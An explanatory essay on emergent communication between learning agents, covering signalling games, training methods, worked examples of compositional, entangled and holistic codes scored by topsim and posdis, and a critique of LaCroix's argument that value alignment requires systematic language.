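# Emergent Communication, Compositionality and Generalization, and Whether Transferring Goals Requires a Systematic Language

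## How agents invent a code and how its structure is measured

Emergent communication is the study of codes that artificial agents invent while they learn to do a task together. The agents start without a shared vocabulary. A sender has information that a receiver needs, and can communicate it only through strings of arbitrary symbols. After many rounds of trial and error, the two usually settle on a code that works. Linguists and cognitive scientists use such simulations to study how human language could have begun, since early languages left no record. Engineers hope to use them to build machines that coordinate with one another and with people.

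The field is older than deep learning. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) describes a 1998 simulation by John Batali in which small neural networks passed each other the meanings of simple phrases such as "you smile". Since about 2016 most experimenters have used general-purpose deep networks, and some now use ready-made language models. The basic setup has hardly changed. *CtD* (2026) still starts from a sender, a receiver and a world that each observes fully or in part.

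People disagree about the form of the codes. Human languages are largely compositional, so a speaker who knows "red" and "triangle" can say "red triangle" without having heard the phrase. The codes of neural networks often lack visible structure of that kind, yet some of them work well for objects that the agents never met in training. This matters to philosophers because of the stronger claim that one agent can robustly pass its goals to another only through a medium with the systematic structure of language. Both disputes draw on the same family of games and the same few ways of scoring a code.

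### Lewis's signalling game

The games descend from *Convention*, a 1969 book by the philosopher David Lewis, who wanted to defend the idea that words have their meanings by convention. An old objection to this idea is that a convention seems to be an agreement, and people need a language to agree on anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) quotes Bertrand Russell's joking version of the objection, in which a parliament of "hitherto speechless elders" meets to decide what to call a cow. Lewis replied with a model in which meanings arise without any agreement, explicit or tacit.

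His simple case was Paul Revere's lantern code from the American Revolution, in which one lantern meant the British were coming by land and two meant they were coming by sea (Planer and Godfrey-Smith, 2020, *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*). Nothing about lanterns favours this code over its reverse. It works because the person who hangs the lanterns and the person who looks out for them have matching habits.

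*Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (Freeborn, 2025) defines the game formally. The game has a set of states of the world, a set of messages and a set of acts. Chance picks a state. The sender's strategy gives, for each state, a probability for each message, and the receiver's strategy gives, for each message, a probability for each act. Both players get the same payoff, usually 1 if the act fits the state and 0 if it does not. With two equally likely states, two messages and two acts, there are exactly two perfect arrangements, which differ only in which message goes with which state. Lewis called such an arrangement a signalling system. The game also has bad equilibria. If the sender transmits the same message in every state, the receiver can only guess, and neither player gains by changing strategy alone.

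Very simple learners can develop a signalling system. In the version Freeborn describes, the sender has an urn for each state, filled with balls that stand for messages, and the receiver has an urn for each message, filled with balls that stand for acts. The sender draws a ball at random from the urn for the current state and sends that message. The receiver then draws a ball at random from the urn for that message and performs that act. After a success, each adds another ball of the same kind to the urn it drew from. This makes early chance successes more likely to be repeated, and a convention forms.

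Modern experiments replace the urns with neural networks and the simple states with objects that have several attributes. They come in two main forms. In a reconstruction game, the receiver must rebuild the sender's whole input from the message. *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2020) used this form, with objects that had two to four attributes and between 4 and 100 possible values for each. In a referential game, the receiver must pick the sender's target out of several candidates. In *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* (2018), a typical case, the sender gets only the target, and the receiver gets the target mixed in with distractors.

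The choice of game affects what the code has to convey. In a reconstruction game every attribute counts in every round, while in a referential game the message only has to distinguish the target from the distractors. Lazaridou and Baroni point out that agents shown pairs of photographs could in principle succeed by comparing the average brightness of patches in the two images, with as few as two symbols and no words for "dog" or "car". Chaabouni and colleagues chose reconstruction partly because codes from referential games vary with the number and kind of distractors.

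### One training step

In the largest set of objects in the experiments of Chaabouni and colleagues, each object has two attributes with 100 possible values each, which makes 10,000 objects. One object, for example, has value 17 on the first attribute and value 52 on the second. The experimenters encode each value as a row of 100 numbers, all 0 except for a single 1, and feed both rows to the sender. A layer of weights turns this input into the sender's internal state, a list of 500 numbers. From that state the network computes a probability for every symbol in its vocabulary and draws one symbol at random according to those probabilities. It then takes that symbol as input, updates its state and draws the next symbol, until the message reaches its fixed length. With three positions and 100 symbols, the channel capacity (the number of distinct messages) is 100³, or one million.

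The receiver, a second network of the same type, reads the message one symbol at a time. Its final state yields two lists of probabilities, one for each attribute's 100 possible values. Training minimizes the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the receiver gave to the true value, averaged over the attributes. If the true values are 17 and 52, and the receiver gave them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, the loss is (0.69 + 2.30)/2, or about 1.5. The loss is 0 if the receiver gave both true values a probability of 1.

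Training adjusts both networks. The receiver learns by ordinary supervised learning. Its loss varies smoothly with its weights, so the standard method, back-propagation, can compute the gradient, which is how much the loss would change for a small change in each weight. Training then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

This chain of calculation breaks at the sender's message because a symbol is an all-or-nothing choice. A small change to one of the sender's weights either leaves the symbol the same, so the loss doesn't change, or switches it to a different symbol, so the loss jumps. Neither case provides a slope to follow. Experimenters could avoid the problem by letting the agents exchange continuous numbers, but Lazaridou and Baroni argue that each network would then have access to the other's internal states, so the two would amount to a single large network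 rather than separate agents.

The usual remedy is REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992. It treats the message as an action and adjusts the probability of the action, which does vary smoothly with the weights. Write $\pi_\theta(m \mid x)$ for the probability that a sender with weights $\theta$ transmits message $m$ for object $x$, and $R(m)$ for the reward. In a reconstruction game the reward can simply be the receiver's loss with the sign reversed, as in *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication* (2022). The sender should increase its expected reward, and the gradient of that quantity is

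$$\nabla_\theta \sum_m \pi_\theta(m \mid x)\,R(m) \;=\; \sum_m \pi_\theta(m \mid x)\,R(m)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(m \mid x)$$

The step from left to right uses only the rule that the derivative of $\log \pi$ is the derivative of $\pi$ divided by $\pi$. The right-hand side is an average over messages that the sender actually transmits, so we can estimate it from a batch of played rounds without differentiating through the symbols or the receiver.

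Suppose the sender chooses A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. It sends B and gets a reward 0.5 higher than usual. The update raises the score behind B by an amount proportional to 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.3 and lowers the score behind A by the same amount. With a step size of 0.1, the probability of B rises from 0.40 to about 0.41. If the reward were lower than usual, the probability of B would fall.

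The gradient estimate is very noisy, because the sender learns only how well the whole message did, not which symbols helped. To reduce this noise, experimenters subtract a baseline from the reward, such as the average recent reward. This leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the probabilities of all messages always sum to 1 and a constant reward therefore favours none of them. Experimenters also add a term that rewards the sender for varying its choices, so that it does not settle too early on a poor code. Chaabouni and colleagues used both techniques, within a software toolkit that *EGG* (2019) introduced for such games.

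*Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games* (2017) used a rival method, Gumbel-softmax, which replaces each drawn symbol during training with a weighted blend of all the symbols. The blend approaches a single symbol as a "temperature" setting falls towards zero. Gradients can flow through the blend, which makes training more stable. Rita, Michel and colleagues object in their tutorial, *Language Evolution with Deep Learning* (2024), that the method is a less realistic model of communication, because the exact error passes from receiver to sender as if their minds were connected.

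Neither method has a built-in preference for orderly messages. In *Emergent Communication*, Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022) showed that if the receiver is always optimal, the sender's objective reduces to the conditional entropy of the object given the message, which is the uncertainty that remains about the object after the message arrives. This entropy is zero whenever each message stands for only one object, even if the assignment is haphazard. Any structure in the code must therefore come from something else, such as how the networks learn or the limits of the channel.

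### Three kinds of code

An example with nine objects shows how different two equally successful codes can be. Each object has a colour and a shape, each with three possible values numbered 0, 1 and 2. The object (1, 2) has colour 1 and shape 2. Each message has two positions, and each position holds one of three symbols, also 0, 1 and 2. There are therefore nine possible messages, one for each object.

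In a compositional code, each symbol stands for one part of the meaning, whatever symbols surround it. For example, an agent could transmit two values in order, so that (1, 2) becomes 12. Kharitonov and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, call this property "naïve compositionality". Their definition is deliberately narrow. They observe that even the most opaque codes they could build would count as compositional under the usual linguistic definition, which requires only that the meaning of an expression be a function of the meanings of its parts and how they combine. The word "naïve" marks a limit of their own definition, which suits only meanings made up of separate parts, unlike much of human language.

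An entangled code follows a rule, but the receiver must read several symbols together to recover any one part of the meaning. Kharitonov and Baroni built one from simple arithmetic. For colour $a$ and shape $b$, the sender transmits the difference and the sum, each modulo 3, which means the remainder after division by 3:

$$m_1 = (a - b) \bmod 3, \qquad m_2 = (a + b) \bmod 3$$

For (1, 2) the difference is −1, which is 2 modulo 3, and the sum is 3, which is 0. The message is 20. Its first symbol alone is no help with either attribute, because the objects (0, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 0) all have messages that begin with 2, and between them they cover every colour and every shape. With both symbols in hand the receiver can solve for everything: $a = 2(m_1 + m_2) \bmod 3$ and $b = 2(m_2 - m_1) \bmod 3$. The construction works for any odd number of values. (For an even number, some pairs of objects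 would share a message.)

A holistic code gives each whole meaning its own arbitrary message, like a lookup table. The last column below shows one of the 362,880 ways to assign nine messages to nine objects, chosen so that it follows no useful rule.

| Object (colour, shape) | Compositional | Entangled | Holistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 00 | 00 | 01 |
| (0, 1) | 01 | 21 | 02 |
| (0, 2) | 02 | 12 | 12 |
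| (1, 0) | 10 | 11 | 00 |
| (1, 1) | 11 | 02 | 21 |
| (1, 2) | 12 | 20 | 10 |
| (2, 0) | 20 | 22 | 20 |
| (2, 1) | 21 | 10 | 11 |
| (2, 2) | 22 | 01 | 22 |

Every column contains each of the nine messages exactly once, so a receiver that has learned any of these codes will identify every object and have zero loss. The codes differ in how much the receiver must learn. The compositional code requires six facts, three for colours and three for shapes, while the holistic code requires nine. With 100 values per attribute, they would require 200 and 10,000 facts. The entangled code reduces to two formulas at any size, provided the learner can find them.

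### The structure of a code and the abilities of an agent

Compositionality is a property of the mapping in such a table, while systematicity is a capacity of an agent. An agent is systematic if, when it can handle some combinations of familiar parts, it can also handle the related combinations. The term comes from a 1988 paper by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, who observed that a person who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) describes systematicity as an entailment between capacities. LaCroix notes in *Biology and Compositionality* (2019) that machine-learning researchers often treat compositionality and systematicity as the same. The distinction also matters for his own argument, because LaCroix, a philosopher,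 is the main defender of the claim about goals.

A code can be compositional while the agent that reads it is not systematic. Freeborn's example has two senders who describe a professor's clothes. One sender's message separates dresses from suits and the other's separates red from blue, so the code is fully compositional. But the standard urn-drawing receiver keeps one urn for each pair of messages, so it learns four unrelated facts. Practice with red dresses does not help it with red suits. If one message goes missing, the receiver also loses the information in the other, whereas a human listener who caught only "red" would still know the colour. Freeborn agrees with LaCroix and the linguist Michael Franke that such receivers have not learned a compositional code at all, and then builds receivers that learn from each message separately and can still use one message when the other is missing.

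The same gap exists in principle for systems that work with explicit symbols. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) retells an argument by the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa, who imagined a machine that computes over a stock of names and verbs and concluded that compositionality does not entail systematicity. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, illustrate this with a grammar in which Ann may only introduce people and Bill and Claire may only take the other roles. Its sentences are built from parts by rules, but "Bill introduced Ann to Claire" is not one of them. They add that someone has to add an extra restriction to get such a grammar, whereas a plain symbolic grammar allows every permutation by default.

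An agent can also behave systematically with a holistic code. Goodale and Mascarenhas imagine a language with just four sentences: *aRa*, *aRb*, *bRa* and *bRb*. An agent that stores all four as a list can handle every related combination, and a list is probably the most efficient way to store them. But a list could just as well have had three entries, so it doesn't explain what Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to know, which is why no minds can handle three of the four sentences but not the fourth.

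Vegner and colleagues distinguish behavioural systematicity, which is judged by what an agent gets right, from representational systematicity, which concerns how its internal states are structured. Message games alone test only behavioural systematicity. To establish representational systematicity, researchers have to examine the networks' internal states.

Generalization here means the agents' accuracy on combinations they did not see in training. For example, the agents might train on blue triangles and red circles and then be tested on blue circles. Chaabouni and colleagues put 90% of all possible objects in the training set and 10% in the test set, and scored only runs in which the agents had exceeded 99.9% accuracy on the training objects. This is an in-domain test, in which the experimenters hold out combinations at random and every part was common in training. The score measures the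 two agents together, since the sender has to compose a message for a new object and the receiver has to interpret it.

A good score is evidence of systematicity, but how strong that evidence is depends on the test. In 1994 the cognitive scientist Robert Hadley distinguished levels of systematicity, which Vegner and colleagues use to grade existing benchmarks. An agent with weak systematicity can handle new combinations of familiar words as long as each word is in a position where it appeared in training. An agent with strong systematicity can also handle words in positions where they never appeared in training. The blue-circle test requires only something like weak systematicity.

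The nine objects illustrate what a receiver needs to pass a held-out test. Suppose training omits (1, 2) and (2, 1). In the compositional code, the receiver has seen the first symbol 1 with two other objects, both of colour 1, and the second symbol 2 with two others, both of shape 2, so it has what it needs to read 12. In the entangled code, the missing messages are 20 and 10, and the receiver can read them if it has learned the arithmetic. In the holistic code, the missing messages are 10 and 11, and the other seven entries don't indicate which message goes with which object. How often real networks find an entangled rule is an empirical question. Chaabouni and colleagues found virtually no correlation between how compositional a code was and how well it generalized.

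### Scoring the structure

To compare codes in this way, researchers need a number for each. The commonest is topographic similarity, or topsim, which the language-evolution researchers Henry Brighton and Simon Kirby introduced in 2006. The idea is that similar meanings should have similar messages. For every pair of objects $x_i$ and $x_j$ with messages $m_i$ and $m_j$, one takes the distance between the meanings, usually the number of attributes on which they differ, and the distance between the messages, usually the number of single-symbol edits that turn one into the other. Then

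$$\text{topsim} = \rho\big(d_{\text{meaning}}(x_i, x_j),\; d_{\text{message}}(m_i, m_j)\big) \quad \text{over all pairs } i < j$$

where $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether one list of numbers rises as the other does.

Chaabouni and colleagues added two measures that look for particular kinds of structure. Positional disentanglement, or posdis, is high if each position in the message carries information about one attribute only. It uses two quantities from information theory. The entropy $H_j$ is the uncertainty about which symbol will appear in position $j$. The mutual information between that position and an attribute is the amount by which the uncertainty shrinks for someone who knows the attribute. For each position, let $I_j^{\text{top}}$ be the highest mutual information with any attribute and $I_j^{\text{next}}$ the second highest. For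 messages of length $L$,

$$\text{posdis} = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{j=1}^{L} \frac{I_j^{\text{top}} - I_j^{\text{next}}}{H_j}$$

A position contributes 1 if it depends on only one attribute, and 0 if it is equally informative about two attributes, whether it carries a lot of information about both or none about either.

Bag-of-symbols disentanglement, or bosdis, is the same calculation with symbol counts in place of positions. It counts how often each symbol in the vocabulary occurs in a message and checks whether that count depends on a single attribute. The order of the symbols does not matter, just as "cats and dogs" means the same as "dogs and cats".

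Topsim can be calculated by hand for the nine objects, which form 36 pairs. In 18 pairs the objects differ in one attribute, and in the other 18 they differ in both. Under the compositional code, two messages differ in as many symbols as their objects differ in attributes. The distance between messages therefore equals the distance between objects for every pair, so topsim is 1.

Under the entangled code, changing only the colour or only the shape changes both the difference and the sum, so both symbols change. If both attributes change, only one symbol does. With three values, each attribute can move by 1 or by 2, and a move of 2 is the same as a move of −1. The two attributes therefore move either by the same amount, which leaves the difference unchanged, or by opposite amounts, which leaves the sum unchanged. Close meanings always have distant messages and vice versa, so topsim is −1.

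Posdis is 1 for the compositional code and 0 for the entangled code. In both codes, each position uses each of its three symbols for three of the nine objects, so its entropy is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. In the compositional code, the first position has mutual information of 1.58 bits with colour and 0 with shape, and the second position has the reverse, so each contributes (1.58 − 0)/1.58 = 1. In the entangled code, knowing the colour or the shape leaves all three symbols equally likely in each position, so every mutual information is 0, even though the two positions together identify the object.

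The holistic code in the table has a topsim of exactly 0. Of the 18 pairs of objects that differ in one attribute, nine have messages one symbol apart and nine have messages two symbols apart, and the other 18 pairs, which differ in both, split the same way. The code's posdis is 0.07 rather than 0 because the second position happens to be slightly more informative about shape than about colour. Such accidents are hard to avoid with only nine objects.

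| Code | Identifies all nine objects | topsim | posdis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional | yes | 1 | 1 |
| Entangled | yes | −1 | 0 |
| Holistic | yes | 0 | 0.07 |

A code with an exact rule therefore scores no better on posdis than a code with no rule. Topsim separates the two here only because the example is so small. For any odd number $n$ of values per attribute, the difference-and-sum code has a topsim of −2/(n − 1). Kharitonov and Baroni used 31 values in their experiments, which gives about −0.07, and few people would distinguish that at a glance from the score of an arbitrary code. The scores also depend on which attributes the experimenter lists. If the experimenter described the nine objects by the difference and the sum instead of by colour and shape, the entangled code would score a perfect 1 on both measures. Such cases are one reason to doubt that the measures detect all the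 structure in a code.

Bosdis can disagree with posdis even on a compositional code. In the table, the symbol 0 may stand for colour 0 or shape 0, so a count of zeros is equally informative about both attributes, and the compositional code has a bosdis of 0. If shapes had their own letters, so that (1, 2) became 1C, bosdis would rise to 1 and posdis would stay at 1. Chaabouni and colleagues also compared the measures on hand-made codes for sixteen objects. Two of the codes had the same topsim of 0.75, but one scored 0.79 on posdis and 0.13 on bosdis, while the other scored 0.43 on posdis and 1 on bosdis. Across all their successful training runs, the correlation between topsim and posdis was only 0.08, so a finding about "compositionality" may depend on which measure is used.

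Researchers still use these measures on new kinds of agent. In *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (2026), a sender with a posdis of 0.75 described physical properties of balls to a receiver that had to compare the elasticity of one ball with the friction of another. The receiver read each property from a separate position in the message, which is the kind of selective reading a high posdis is meant to indicate.

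Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Structure*, measured topsim in a referential game between two copies of a commercial language model. The game had eight objects, 27 possible messages and four candidates per round. Some pairs of agents could consult a public table of the messages that had worked so far. In the last 50 of 200 rounds, these pairs were right 83% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, but their average topsim was −0.002, so their code was in effect a memorized lookup table. Pairs that could look back only at their last 20 rounds reached a topsim of 0.35 but were right only 66% of the time, and on average three-quarters of the objects shared a message with another object. Each figure is an average over three runs, and topsim varied so much between runs that the gap between 0.35 and zero is weak evidence of a real difference in structure. The first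 group's accuracy is a firmer result, and those pairs achieved it without any measurable tendency to give similar objects similar messages.

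## The case that goals can be passed on only in a systematic language

The language-model pairs that shared a public table coordinated well on eight objects without any measurable structure in their code. Sharing goals may require more than such a code. LaCroix (2024) argues in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* that "linguistic communication is a necessary condition for robust value alignment". Value alignment means getting an AI system to act on the values of the people it serves. LaCroix equates the system's "values" with its objective function, the quantity that training maximizes or minimizes, such as the loss in a message game. The paper was published in *Philosophical Studies* and first appeared as a 2022 preprint, *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*.

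The claim states only a necessary condition, and LaCroix grants that people who share a language often fail to align their values. He applies the claim to all agents, natural or artificial, which includes the agents in message games. If he is right, two agents whose code lacks the structure of language should be unable to pass complex goals to each other. Even if his arguments don't prove necessity, he thinks they make it plausible that language is "highly valuable" for alignment.

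### Delegation, contracts and information

The argument starts from the principal-agent problem in economics. One party, the principal, gives a task to another, the agent, whose interests may differ, as when an employer hires a worker. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compared AI alignment to this problem in 2019. LaCroix goes further by treating alignment as an instance of it, with a human as the principal and an AI system as the agent.

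A result from the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort suggests that the trouble comes from one party being unable to see what the other does, rather than from their conflict of interest. Suppose a job is worth 100 to an employer and takes effort that the worker values at 30. If the employer can see whether the worker does the job, a contract can pay 31 for doing it and nothing otherwise. The worker gains 1 by working and 0 by idling, so she works, and the employer keeps 69. Their interests still conflict, but the contract makes the conflict harmless. If the employer can't see the work, the contract fails, because a worker who idles can also claim the 31 and end up 30 better off than one who works.

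LaCroix describes three information problems that can undermine a contract. A job applicant knows more about her own skills than the hiring committee does (hidden knowledge). An insured person can take risks that the insurer doesn't observe (hidden action). In the third case, both parties know the truth but no one else can verify it, so the agent can misreport it.

An agent can also fail its principal when their interests don't conflict. Suppose the principal picks one of ten numbers, the agent has to guess it, and both get paid if the guess is right. The agent will guess wrong nine times out of ten unless the principal can tell it the number. LaCroix notes that simple signalling games have a similar structure.

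He concludes that alignment is mainly a problem of information. Agents therefore need a way to transfer information, and the more complex the gap between them, the richer the channel has to be. He argues that only language can transfer information to an arbitrary degree of specificity, so complex cases of alignment require it. His own definition of the alignment problem does not fit this conclusion well. Under it, the problem can arise when the agent's objective function differs from the principal's true objective, or when one party lacks information that the other has. If a wrong objective is enough by itself, missing information can't be the root of every case.

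LaCroix relies partly on the human case for the step from complexity to language. People use language to pass on subtle norms to their children, who have human-level intelligence and whom they only partly control. He draws on work by Planer and the philosopher Kim Sterelny to argue that human cooperation and communication grew together, because people who cooperate across distance and time have to report events that their listeners did not witness. Research on children's sign languages also suggests that a language needs more vocabulary and structure when its users share less background. This is good evidence that language and complex cooperation occur together in one species. But every human society has language, so there is no society without it to compare against, and the human case can't show whether language is necessary or only very useful.

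### What systematicity adds

LaCroix attributes the expressive range of language to its compositionality. Speakers combine words into phrases and phrases into larger phrases, and many philosophers take this to explain both systematicity and productivity, the ability to produce and understand an unlimited number of sentences. LaCroix calls these features "almost certainly useful and very likely necessary" for cooperation among linguistic agents. The argument relies heavily on the claim that they are "very likely necessary", since the rest of it establishes only that agents need to transfer information.

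A code does not need structure to transfer information precisely. Suppose a warehouse robot can have 10,000 goals, each of which is to take one of 100 objects to one of 100 places. To pick out one goal, a message has to carry log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3, bits. A holistic code with 10,000 arbitrary messages does this as exactly as a compositional code. But agents who have learned the compositional code's 200 signals, one for each object and place, can also express combinations they never practised. The case for a systematic language therefore has to rest on the need to handle goals that the agents have not met before, rather than on precision.

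Fodor and Pylyshyn illustrated the same ability in 1988 by contrasting speakers of a language with someone who memorizes an enormous phrase book. Because the entries are independent of each other, that person could know how to say "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John". Native speakers never have gaps like that. Fodor and Pylyshyn attributed this to the two sentences having the same parts, each of which contributes roughly the same meaning to both. They argued that mental representations must have parts too, because nobody can think that John loves the girl without also being able to think that the girl loves John. They preferred this argument to one from productivity, the ability to produce an unlimited number of sentences, because it needs a weaker premise. A critic can deny that people have that ability, since no one has ever done so, but it is hard to deny that people who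 understand "John loves the girl" also understand "the girl loves John".

Their target was connectionism, the attempt to explain the mind with neural networks. McLaughlin (2009), in *Systematicity redux*, restates the challenge as a dilemma. If connectionists can't explain the systematicity of thought, their theory of the mind is inadequate. If they explain it by building a language of thought (a system of structured mental symbols) out of neurons, they have not offered an alternative to the language of thought.

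Fodor and Pylyshyn argued from what a mind can do to how its representations are structured. LaCroix's argument needs a further step, because its conclusion is about the language two minds use to communicate. A sender could represent the object and the place as separate numbers, transmit their sum and difference, and rely on the receiver to calculate the original numbers. Both agents would be systematic, but no symbol in their messages would stand for an object or a place.

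### The rigidity of objective functions

A second argument, which does not depend on contracts, starts from the brittleness of early AI systems. Programmers wrote their rules by hand, and nobody can write a rule for every contingency. Deep learning made behaviour more flexible, since a network learns from data how to act. But programmers still fix the objective function by hand, and LaCroix argues that this leaves the system's "values" as brittle as the old rules were. An objective function is only a proxy for what people want, and people's values change. He infers that a system needs a way to receive new information about those values, and he takes language to be necessary for this.

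This supports the need for a channel more directly than the need for language. A thermostat's owner can turn its dial to 19.5 degrees even if nobody has ever chosen that temperature, and this passes on a new goal without words or grammar. A dial is a simple case, and LaCroix accepts that simple channels can align simple values. But to reach his conclusion, he has to show that no extension of such devices could handle complex values, and the comparison with hand-written rules doesn't show this.

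Another option is to let the system infer people's goals from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the system has a reward function and looks for behaviour that earns a high reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from observed behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. LaCroix objects that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero for everything explains all behaviour, because every action is then as good as any other. The method also assumes, falsely, that the people it observes act optimally. Finally, working out people's preferences by watching them takes much longer than asking, and in high-stakes cases there may be no time to watch.

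The point about speed supports the weaker claim that language is highly valuable. The point about ambiguity might support the claim that language is necessary, but it applies to language too. LaCroix calls it effectively the same as the problem of rule-following, which the philosopher Saul Kripke developed from the work of Ludwig Wittgenstein. In Kripke's best-known example, someone has only ever added numbers below 57. Their past uses of the word "plus" fit addition, but they also fit a rule that gives the same answers as addition for numbers below 57 and gives 5 in all other cases. If a finite number of examples can never settle which rule a person follows, someone who learns the word "plus" is in the same position as someone who watches behaviour. In practice both succeed, because they already expect some rules more than others and because further examples rule out alternatives.

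### Language models as a test case

LaCroix denied in 2024 that large language models give grounds for optimism, although they might seem to provide what he asks for. He describes them as "impressive syntax engines" that learn the form of language without its meaning, and says that readers supply the meaning. He also argued that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of making models behave as people want, can protect only against accidental harms.

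LaCroix's own criterion is more generous than this verdict, since he allows that a merely functional understanding of language could be enough to solve some forms of misalignment. One reader of the forum post *Natural language alignment* commented that there were already agents "pursuing goals stated in English", and people now routinely give AI systems tasks in ordinary sentences. By a functional standard, then, people do pass goals to machines in language, though this doesn't show whether the machines also share people's broader values.

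The post suggests aligning an advanced model by giving it a collection of alignment research and telling it to be aligned in the sense that the researchers are trying to get at. Almost every conventional safety researcher the author consulted objected that such a short command contains too little information. The author replied that the command does not have to contain all the necessary information, because the model can draw on what it learned from its training text. *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* defends the related view that agents built around language models help with several difficulties that arise when developers train a system on an objective function.

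Such cases are better evidence that language is a convenient way to state goals than that it is necessary. Even if it is merely convenient, systems that handle language should be easier to direct. LaCroix argues that a future model with real understanding would support his view if it led to better-aligned systems, but the support would be slight because both views predict that result. A test of necessity would need agents that align complex goals without language. The reply about short commands also weakens his case a little. If a brief instruction is enough because the receiver already knows so much, the receiver is relying mostly on shared background. LaCroix himself accepts, following the psychologist Michael Tomasello, that agents with enough common ground can commit to a joint task without complex language.

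### Contracts without courts

In the example of the employer and the worker, seeing the work helped only because the employer could then pay or refuse to pay. LaCroix notes that the usual solutions also assume that an independent party, such as a court, can verify the facts.

It's not clear what would play these roles for an AI system, which may not own property, want wages or fear legal penalties. If such a system's objectives conflict with its user's, complete information will not remove the conflict. Misaligned values would then be enough to cause a problem, which LaCroix denies. He concedes in a footnote that his claim about complete information is provable only within an idealized economic model, and that one might question whether it holds in the real world.

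A possible defense of the argument is that complete information about an AI system would give its developers more power than any contract gives an employer, since they could retrain the system or decline to use it. This seems right, but it gives little support to the claim that language is necessary. Developers can get the information by testing the system and examining its internal states, without asking it anything.

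Talk is also a weak remedy for private information when interests conflict. An unskilled applicant can claim in perfect English to be skilled, and where no court can verify the facts, language makes them easier to misreport. Communication helps most when the parties want the same thing, as in the number game. LaCroix can reply that he never called language sufficient, but he still needs to argue that it is necessary in cases where the main remedies are monitoring and penalties.

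Nyrup (2026), in *Travis LaCroix, Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem*, raises a different objection to the principal-agent analogy, which LaCroix also uses in the 2025 textbook under review. A human agent usually knows more about its own behaviour and abilities than the principal does. An AI system does not necessarily have any such information, and may not be able to use it as a person would. This matters for the claim about language because no message can transfer information that neither party has. Nyrup still agrees that it is risky to delegate tasks to a system one knows little about, and fully endorses treating badly specified objectives as a problem of delegation. He proposes using the name "value alignment problem" only for badly specified objectives, in which case LaCroix's argument from information would lose its starting point.

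### Whether other media would serve, and whether English is systematic

LaCroix uses "linguistic communication" to mean roughly natural language. But formal languages are compositional too. The meaning of a logical formula or a computer program depends on its parts and their arrangement, and either can be arbitrarily complex. If compositionality is what matters, a formal language should work as well as English.

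LaCroix's partial answer is that some objectives are difficult or impossible to express in a programming language. For example, "be tactful with customers" is harder to formalize than an order to take a lamp to shelf 12. But the advantage of English here comes from its many vague words that people already use in similar ways, rather than from its systematic structure.

LaCroix could instead widen the term "linguistic" to cover any general and systematic medium. Logic would then count as linguistic, and so would a suitable code invented by neural networks. The claim would be easier to defend, but it would no longer have much to do with natural language. It would also risk being true by definition, unless researchers can tell whether a medium is systematic without first checking whether it passes on goals.

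Even natural language may not meet the standard. Johnson (2004), in *On the Systematicity of Language and Thought*, argues that it is not systematic in the sense philosophers usually mean. By his definition of that sense, any two expressions of the same grammatical kind in a systematic language can replace each other in any sentence and leave it grammatical. English fails this test because "put" and "stow" are both transitive verbs, but "John stowed his gear" is grammatical and "John put his gear" is not. Likewise, one can say "Alice showed Martha the book" but not "Alice described Martha the book".

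Dividing words into finer kinds, so that "put" and "stow" no longer belong together, doesn't solve the problem. Johnson uses three other verbs to explain why.

| Verb | Mary ___ the meat | The meat ___ | Mary ___ (as the cook or eater) |
|---|---|---|---|
| boiled | yes | yes | no |
| ate | yes | no | yes |
| cooked | yes | yes | yes |

"Cook" is best treated as belonging to two overlapping kinds of verb. Like "boil", it lets its object become the subject, and like "eat", it can drop its object. Finer division would put each verb in a kind of its own and leave these similarities unexplained. If a kind were instead defined as a set of words that can always replace one another, every possible language would be systematic and the claim would be empty. Compositionality scores have a similar weakness, since an entangled code can get a perfect score if the experimenter lists the attributes differently.

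Johnson adds that the only truly systematic systems of any complexity he knows of are the languages of logic and mathematics, which people designed to be systematic. If passing on goals required systematicity in his strict sense, English would be unsuitable and logic would be ideal. LaCroix's argument can still hold, because it only requires that agents be able to express every goal related to the ones they can already express, not that they use the same sentence pattern for all of them. Johnson's examples are about grammatical form, and he points out that a speaker can still get an idea across by rephrasing it. For example, a speaker who can't say "John put his gear" in grammatical English can say "John put his gear somewhere."

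### LaCroix's earlier case against compositionality

In 2019, five years before the article on alignment, LaCroix argued on evolutionary grounds that researchers in emergent communication were wrong to make compositionality their main target. Among monkeys and apes, the main evidence for compositional calls comes from a few species of African forest monkey, whose last common ancestor with humans lived about 25 million years ago. If that ancestor already had simple compositional syntax, almost all of its descendants must have lost it. The forest monkeys must have kept it unchanged for more than 20 million years, while human ancestors developed it into full language in two million years or less. LaCroix finds this implausible and concludes that if language evolved gradually, compositionality can't be the right thing to explain.

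The conclusion is too strong. A simple form of compositional syntax could have arisen among human ancestors after their line split from the chimpanzees'. Humans are the only surviving species on their side of that split, so the absence of compositional calls in living apes is not evidence against this.

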